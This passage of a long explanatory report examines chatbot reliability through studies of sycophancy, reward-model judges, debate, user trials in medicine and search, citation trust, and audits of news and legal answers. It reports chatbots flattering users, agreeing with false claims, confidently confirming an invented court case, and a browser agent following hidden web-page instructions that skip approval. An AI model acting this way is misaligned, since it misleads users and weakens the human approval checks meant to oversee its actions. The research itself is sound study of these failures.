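Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs a warning. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three collections of human judgements. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

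| Collection | Who judged | All claims | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training data | Crowd-workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple view that judges generally reward flattery. But a model trained on many examples of justified agreement might still learn that agreement is rewarded, and the formula above shows how a modest preference can grow. The large gap for Chatbot Arena also matters because it concerns the cases where a user most needs to hear a different opinion.

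Sycophancy can also arise after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much flattery people want. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, and The Decoder reports that participants consistently preferred the sycophantic models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial choice than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic one less useful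 and less enjoyable.

Perhaps people like roughly the amount of validation that chatbots already give, but dislike getting much more. The topics also differed. Cheng's experiments dealt with personal conflicts, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks concerned money or forecasts, where a bad recommendation is easier to resent.

Newer models are better at resisting one obvious request for agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Older models tended to agree slightly more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" Most newer ones agreed less with the "right?" version. But when the user wrote "maybe?" instead of "right?", agreement rose by 27 points on average. Writing "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24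 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

The newer models seem to have learned to be wary of a particular phrase, but less direct hints still influence them. Parikh also tested four open models at different stages of training. There was no difference between "right?" and "maybe?" after pretraining, but by the end of post-training the difference ranged from 10 to 28 points.

### Experts, more time and better access to sources

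Expert judges can help when ordinary judges lack knowledge. In the GPT-4o episode, some experts noticed a problem that had not shown up in users' ratings, but OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight. Experts also disagree with each other, and the physicians who checked HealthBench's grader did so fairly often. Experts may also not know what a user wanted. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, three experts chose the same answer as the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

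More time helps judges only if they can use it to consult the evidence. One of the reward models in Wen's story experiment was trained on data from people who worked without a time limit. Training with that reward model still raised the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 24 percentage points, probably because it did not have access to the stories. Wen and colleagues did not vary how much time the judges had, so we can't tell from their experiment how many mistakes an extra ten minutes would have prevented.

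The best evidence that checking sources helps comes from the attempt to repeat that experiment. After training, accuracy was still close to chance with shortened stories but reached 72% with full stories. Both the answering model and the reward model received the full text, so the result doesn't show how much each model's access contributed to the gain. The equivalent for a chatbot that searches the web would be to give the reward model the full pages behind an answer as well as the quotations the chatbot selected.

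Developers can also change what a judge looks for. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model picked less sycophantic answers. Instructions can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with rubrics that played those values down.

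Telling the chatbot itself not to be sycophantic is less dependable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that this produced moderate improvements in six models and sometimes backfired. When asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, the models showed almost no sycophancy and still responded to real evidence.

### AI critics and debate

An AI critic is a model that reads an answer and points out possible errors to the person judging it. This can help because finding a mistake unaided is often harder than confirming one. In programming, for example, a critic might supply an input that makes the program fail, so the judge only has to run the program on that input. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues reported that such help works for code.

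How much a critic helps a judge depends on whether they miss different errors. The automatic fact-checker EAVer accepted 42% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark. If EAVer were the critic for a judge who misses half of such claims when working alone, and either could reject a claim, 21% of the unsupported claims would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but 42% would if the judge also missed every claim that EAVer accepts. A critic can also mislead a judge by objecting to something true, especially if the judge can't check the objection.

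In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or another model decides between them. Suppose someone asks whether a character in a story stole a letter. One model quotes the scene where she hides it in her coat, and the other quotes a later page that reveals the letter was hers. A judge who saw only the first argument would probably accept it. OpenAI had hoped debate would expose this kind of selective quotation.

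In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on the same collection of stories that Wen's team used. They reported that better debaters helped judges find the truth, whereas a more persuasive model had the opposite effect in Wen's experiment. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wen's judges heard from only one side, although the two studies also gave their judges different information.

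Wen and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that most research on critics and debate had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, where judges most need help. Debate also requires at least one side to find the evidence against a false answer, which may not happen when many websites repeat the same mistake.

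## Experiments with people who use the answers

A chatbot's answer helps someone only if they supply the right details, understand the reply and can tell when to believe it. Researchers can test this by giving people problems with known answers and randomly assigning them to use a chatbot or something else. Audits of medical answers check the text, but not what patients do after reading it.

### A trial of medical self-assessment

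*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a trial led from the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had separately listed the relevant conditions.

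Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searched the web before replying, and the other two apparently answered from memory. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

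| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

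The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. Access to web search did not noticeably help the people who used Command R+.

Some of the models' knowledge went unused because participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages lacked information the model needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. That person was told to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

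An even larger loss came after the model replied. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their answers. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which required only one match and so favored longer lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33. But participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those the participants listed, so picking suggestions at random would have been nearly as accurate.

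Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as HalluHard, in which a language model plays the user.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

A newer and much larger trial tested a remedy for incomplete descriptions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let users lead the conversation. The other four interviewed them, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose.

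The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant. Accuracy was on average 28% higher for the four versions that interviewed users than for the version led by users, and each of the four was more accurate than that version. Accuracy was 78% with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot did.

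Only about 9% of the participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures depend on those who had sought care and shared the result. Breda and colleagues also didn't measure what people concluded from the chatbot's list, only the list itself. They attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or mistaken descriptions. But the Oxford participants lost more accuracy after the chatbot had replied than before, so better interviewing may solve only the smaller part of the problem.

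### Chatbot search against web search

People who search the web have to combine information from several pages, which takes time but also gives them chances to notice mistakes. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) measured both effects with 90 online workers. Participants chose between pairs of cars for an imaginary delivery service by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which apparently answered from memory.

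The chatbot cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On four routine comparisons, 95% of chatbot users and 92% of search engine users chose correctly, a difference that was not significant. Chatbot users rated the experience 4.4 out of 5 on average, while search engine users rated it 3.1.

For the fifth comparison, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The model often gave the figure with the rear seats up, although the instructions specified seats down. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the chatbot.

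The participants' choices followed the chatbot's answers. Of the 30 who asked it a single question, 23 received the wrong answer and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven received the right answer and chose correctly. The wrong figure was suspiciously small for such a large car, but nobody who saw it asked for that measurement again. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

A modern chatbot with a browser would probably get this cargo space right, so the 47% is weak evidence about current error rates. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a plausible wrong number from a tool that has just given them several correct answers.

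### Marking the doubtful passages

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements according to the probability the model had given them. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, a second also saw the more probable numbers in green, and a third saw plain text. The 120 participants used an older model, GPT-3, because its probabilities were available.

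On the comparison where the answer contained an error, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red markings and 58% with both colours. The markings helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with markings. On the preceding comparison, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 people with markings asked one, so the red markings did not make people check everything.

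More than 40% of people chose wrongly despite the markings. The researchers also arranged the test so that the wrong numbers were usually red. In ordinary use, a model may give a high probability to a popular misconception, and a green marking would then make the error look safer.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that marking doubtful passages lowered people's trust in an answer. Their participants spent less time on marked answers, whereas those in the car experiment asked more questions. One likely reason is that Li and Aral removed the links from the marked answers and provided no way to ask a follow-up question, so people could not easily act on the warning.

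### Whether links raise trust

Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with links to sources, and others saw the same text without links. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

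Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions. For seven of the questions, the researchers also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. The result shows that people overlook one bad link, but they might not trust an answer in which every link was bad, since the other links in these answers may still have been good.

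Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested that stronger case in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant search results or web addresses taken from other participants' questions.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, so participants partly noticed the difference. When they had inspected the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. The relevant citations came from a search made after ChatGPT had written its answers, so they were not the answers' real sources.

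People rarely checked the citations. Ding and colleagues recorded a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Opening a source with a mouse requires moving it over the link first, so people probably read a source for even fewer answers.

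Li and Aral's figures cannot fill this gap because they counted every click on the page, including those people needed to enter their ratings. Links added about a third of a click and six seconds per question, so some people probably did look at them, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had noticed the bad links.

The participants in both experiments had little reason to check, because being wrong had no consequences for them. But the results fit the votes in Search Arena, where irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did.

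### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying too heavily on a machine's suggestions. It can make people act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine did not mention it. Accepting advice that is usually right is sensible, so researchers can detect the bias only in cases where the machine is wrong, as it was about the cargo space.

Experts are less easily swayed by an assistant's answer, but a convincing citation can make them more likely to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 questions. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether its citations supported its answer, and could then change their own.

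Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a mistake when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

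The physicians kept about 65% of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that pure automation bias would have made them accept almost all of CORA's answers. The physicians were using the citations as evidence. This usually helped, because CORA was right more often when a citation supported its answer, but it misled them when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer.

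The researchers did not randomly assign which answers had supporting citations, so the table does not prove that the citations caused the difference. Misleading citations may have been more common on hard questions, where physicians were less sure of themselves. The groups in the bottom row are also small, although a 57-point gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers than they did by checking them. They kept 31 right answers when the advice was wrong, but missed 61 chances to correct a mistake. Checking improves the overall result only if people can tell which answers to reject, which requires knowledge that the machine lacks.

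### When a model acts in the browser

A model that controls a browser can also fill in forms, send messages and spend money. To limit mistakes, developers can make the software pause before an action that is hard to undo and show the user an approval request. The user can approve the action, refuse it or take over. Developers can set fixed rules for which actions need approval, but the rules may miss an unusual one. If the model determines when approval is needed, it may omit a necessary request, especially if it follows hidden instructions on a web page.

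In the earlier ferry example, suppose the chatbot asks the woman to approve a booking for one foot passenger on Sunday at 18:40. She would probably notice that it has left out her car, but she wouldn't notice that no ferries run that Sunday, because she asked the chatbot to check the timetable. Approval is therefore better at catching actions the user doesn't want than at catching false information. It should also help against hidden instructions if the request shows the actual recipient and amount, not just the model's summary.

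None of these experiments tested approval requests, and the approval rate in a real product would not show how often people approve without looking. If one request in 100 deserves refusal, someone who reads every request carefully approves 99%, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A developer could learn more by recording how long people look at each request, or by occasionally inserting a test request that people should refuse but that does no harm if approved.

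The car experiment gives some reason to expect that people will approve answers carelessly, since participants accepted an odd-looking number without asking again. It also suggests that a few well-chosen warnings work better than constant ones, because the red markings drew attention to particular numbers. People may take more care when their own money is at stake than they did in this paid online task.

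### Old models and new users

The Oxford team collected the conversations for its trial between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several updates to it. The trial can't show how well people would do with the chatbots of late 2026, which may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports a test of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 medical cases, with no users involved. Newer models were not better overall, and the best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time. Taking the least urgent of several recommendations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the models probably tended to be too cautious. The people in the Oxford trial, by contrast, more often underestimated how urgent their case was.

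How many people a chatbot misleads depends on how often it is wrong and how often its users accept a wrong answer. A better model is wrong less often, but its users may accept a larger share of its errors, because people who seldom see an error have less reason to check. Suppose an old chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its users accept half of those errors, so that 5% of its answers mislead someone. If a new one is wrong 2% of the time and its users accept 90% of the errors, that figure falls to 1.8%, but each error is more likely to do harm.

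A fifteen-minute experiment can measure how people respond to one planted error, but not how their habits change after months of mostly correct answers. To study that, researchers could follow the same users for longer. They could also repeat the Oxford trial with each new generation of models, since its scenarios are public. Future models may have been trained on those scenarios, however, so later trials will need some new ones.

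## Audits and failures of chatbots in public use

In an audit, researchers or journalists question the chatbots that the public uses and check the answers. This tests the model, the search engine behind it and the developer's standing instructions together, but the result depends heavily on which questions the auditors ask and what they count as a failure. Failure rates published in 2025 and 2026 range from under 5% to 90%, and much of that range comes from these choices.

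### Finding and crediting news articles

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Its researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an extract from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also made more errors, mainly because they declined less often.

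Few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from, and a tool that fails at this could still answer a question about the news correctly. The researchers also used only extracts for which a Google search listed the article among the first three results, so the task was possible, but the study doesn't measure how often Google would have failed on other extracts. Some of the publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites, so a tool that respected the block may have had no way to find the article, though it could have said so instead of guessing.

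The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a broader audit in late May and early June 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four chatbots. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own. As the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem:

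| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquotation, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers. Gemini also raises the 45% average a good deal, as the other three chatbots average 34%. One of Gemini's worst answers, on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material.

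The share of answers with significant problems, excluding sourcing, varied widely by type of question. It was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing. Other difficult questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, have no agreed answer, so the ratings depend partly on the judge.

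The study's design may have raised the failure rates. The journalists began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own broadcaster's reports where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. They also judged the answers while working for organisations that want regulators to act against AI companies, although they know their own stories better than most outside judges.

The BBC had run a similar audit a few months earlier. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the first round to 0.5% across all of the second, so the chatbots did not improve by refusing more questions. The German international broadcaster DW wrote on its project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

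### Same-day news in 2026

A newer audit measured accuracy more directly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on stories that the BBC had published the same day. For two weeks in February 2026, they took stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Software turned these into 2,100 questions with five possible answers each. The models could search the web, and their scores were:

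| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are far better than one would expect from the 2025 news audits, but the multiple-choice format helped. With search switched off, models still chose correctly on 51% to 61% of the questions, even though the events happened after their training and random guessing would score 20%. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the models had to answer in their own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot.

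Search was responsible for most of the errors as well as most of the successes. In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the model had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. The exact split is uncertain because the three language models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on just over half of them, but search failures clearly outnumbered reading failures.

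Some of these errors may not be false statements. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, whereas an English-language industry site said 10–12%. A model that answered 10% was wrong by the answer key, but a reader would have to find out which source was right. The audit measures agreement with one article, which is usually but not always the same as accuracy.

Every model was least accurate on questions in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. For the Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. Suzgun and colleagues attribute part of the gap in accuracy to the larger number of local stories in the Hindi service, but the gap remained when they compared stories on the same topic. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) acknowledges that the researchers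 sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

The researchers also made one detail false in some of the English questions, such as who had said something. This comes close to the larger test of false assumptions that was still missing after WebGPT's test of 60 questions. Four leading models had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 answered correctly 70% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 only 19%.

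Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the false detail in 80% of cases and Grok 4 in 59%, but Grok gave more right answers because its searches often turned up the true facts. A user who reads only Grok's final answer might get the right fact without learning that the question contained a false one. In early 2026, a chatbot could answer nine in ten well-formed questions correctly and still be easy to mislead, though developers have since replaced most of these models.

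In May 2026, the company Forum AI published a much less favourable result. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 questions put to four chatbots, and counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 36% is still a poor result, but quoting the 90% as an error rate would make factual errors seem two and a half times as common as Forum AI found.

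### False claims, and the comparison with search engines

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web:

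| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots therefore misled people more often but also gave more acceptable answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly says the changes made chatbots more useful for some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods. Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase in false claims, because the share of the chatbots' answers that contained false claims also rose, from 26% to 35%. The newly answered questions may have been harder, or the searches may have led the chatbots to bad pages.

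Whether auditors count refusals as failures can even reverse the trend. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusals to discuss sensitive subjects, which their audit counts as failures. If the earlier audits had also counted refusals as failures, their failure rate would have fallen from 49% to 35% instead of nearly doubling.

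Other NewsGuard results suggest some improvement since 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January. But the company tests new claims each time and used only ten in that round, so a few unusually easy ones could account for much of the change.

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested whether people would do better with an ordinary search engine than with a chatbot, which none of these figures measures. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. When Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, pro-Kremlin sites blamed Ukraine. The leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected that premise.

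According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots with web access debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting as failures only answers that did none of these things. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines' ordinary links.

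The scoring gave the search engines a slight advantage, which makes the chatbots' better result more convincing. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. If nine links repeated it and one corrected it, the page passed, even though a reader might well open one of the nine. But the test covered only 15 stories, all of which NewsGuard had already fact-checked. Chatbots may do worse on newer falsehoods that nobody has corrected.

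AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Overall, they still debunked the false stories more often than not. Google's summaries debunked most of them, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most. NPR did not test why summaries do worse, but companies probably use less computing power for a summary that has to appear immediately for a very large number of searches.

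Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Its first point is fair, since the test is weak evidence about everyday searches. The second is weaker, because many users would never reach context that appears late in an answer. For example, Meta AI told users that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such story. The answer mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

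### Public rules and consumer advice

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the title that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gave to the first results of a benchmark it began in 2026. It put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality
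- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a reader in Scotland could get an answer that was right only for England. In a few cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

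Asking the same questions every day reveals errors that a single test would usually miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a one-day audit has a 90% chance of recording it as correct. Over 70 days, the chance of seeing at least one error is above 99.9%. But repeating questions doesn't broaden an audit's coverage, and 22 questions cover very little of what people ask. The Open Data Institute (ODI) instead tested 11 models using more than 22,000 questions and answers generated from the UK government's website. It found that the models were competitive with one another but that their results varied too much to be trusted fully.

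Full Fact's earlier trial was less encouraging. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after it published its fact-checks. Publishing a correction therefore does not always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim, perhaps because their searches do not find the correction. The two results do not show that the models improved in between, because the trial used false claims, while the benchmark also includes ordinary factual questions.

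Mistakes about elections can be especially harmful because voters have little time to discover them. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services* reports that the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about UK elections. These included a wrong election date, wrong information about voter ID and an invented expenses scandal. One of the five services was Replika, a companion app that few people would use to look up voting rules, so the average may differ from the error rate a typical voter sees.

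The consumer organisation Which? found AI tools very useful for basic research but too often inaccurate on details. TechRound gives scores of 70% for Google's AI Overviews, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. One question wrongly gave the annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. Which? also reported that Copilot, answering another test question, wrongly told travellers that they are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight.

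### Medical answers

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, June 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers to medical questions were "highly problematic". This is a serious rate if the questions resemble the ones patients ask, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors or health websites would do on the same questions. Physicians also make mistakes. In the experiment with the search assistant CORA, they got 29% of the questions wrong before they saw its advice, though those questions were probably much harder, so the two rates are not comparable.

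Auditing a chatbot's answers also does not show what patients do with them. Participants in the Oxford trial often did not use a model's correct suggestions, and some patients may likewise ignore bad advice.

### Legal research tools and invented cases

Lawyers have tools that search collections of real cases and statutes instead of the open web. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools with about 200 legal questions in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Each tool's hallucination rate was between 17% and 33%, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 without access to a legal database.

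Retrieving real documents reduced errors but was far from eliminating them, although some of the companies had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI had a similarly low hallucination rate but was much less useful, because it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions. The researchers included difficult questions and some with false assumptions. The companies have also had two years since the test to improve their tools.

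A chatbot can invent a court case as well as misdescribe a real one. In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an airline injury, submitted a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. A federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases were not there.

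Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held more than 500 decisions involving AI-invented material, and it has presumably grown a good deal since. It includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it, so it can't be used to calculate how often the problem occurs. More cases could mean that lawyers and people representing themselves use AI more, that they check its output less, or that judges have become better at spotting invented material. In November 2026, Stanford HAI announced research that uses such documented cases to calibrate detectors and track the spread of AI in four US state court systems.

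Confirming that each case exists would catch nearly all the inventions, but not a real case cited for something the court never decided. Search may make this error a larger share of the total, as it did for GPT-5.2 on HalluHard's research questions. A lawyer can find such errors only by reading the relevant part of the decision, which takes much longer than looking up its name. Convincing citations can also increase automation bias, so a lawyer who has confirmed that ten cases exist may feel less need to read them.

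### Comparing chatbots with people

Most of these auditors did not ask people the same questions, so they could not compare the chatbots' error rates with those of humans. Journalists, librarians and lawyers also make mistakes, and many chatbot users would otherwise ask a friend or read the first page they find. When NPR told Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, that chatbots had debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, he said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. His comparison is an informed guess, but an auditor could measure how well students do.

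For example, the EBU could have given its 30 questions to people with five minutes and an ordinary search engine, mixed their answers with the chatbots', and had the journalists rate them all without knowing who wrote which. The chatbots' 45% rate of significant problems would look unremarkable if the rate for people were 40%, but alarming if it were 10%. Because chatbots answer much faster, a fair report would also give the time each answer took.

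### Old results quoted as current

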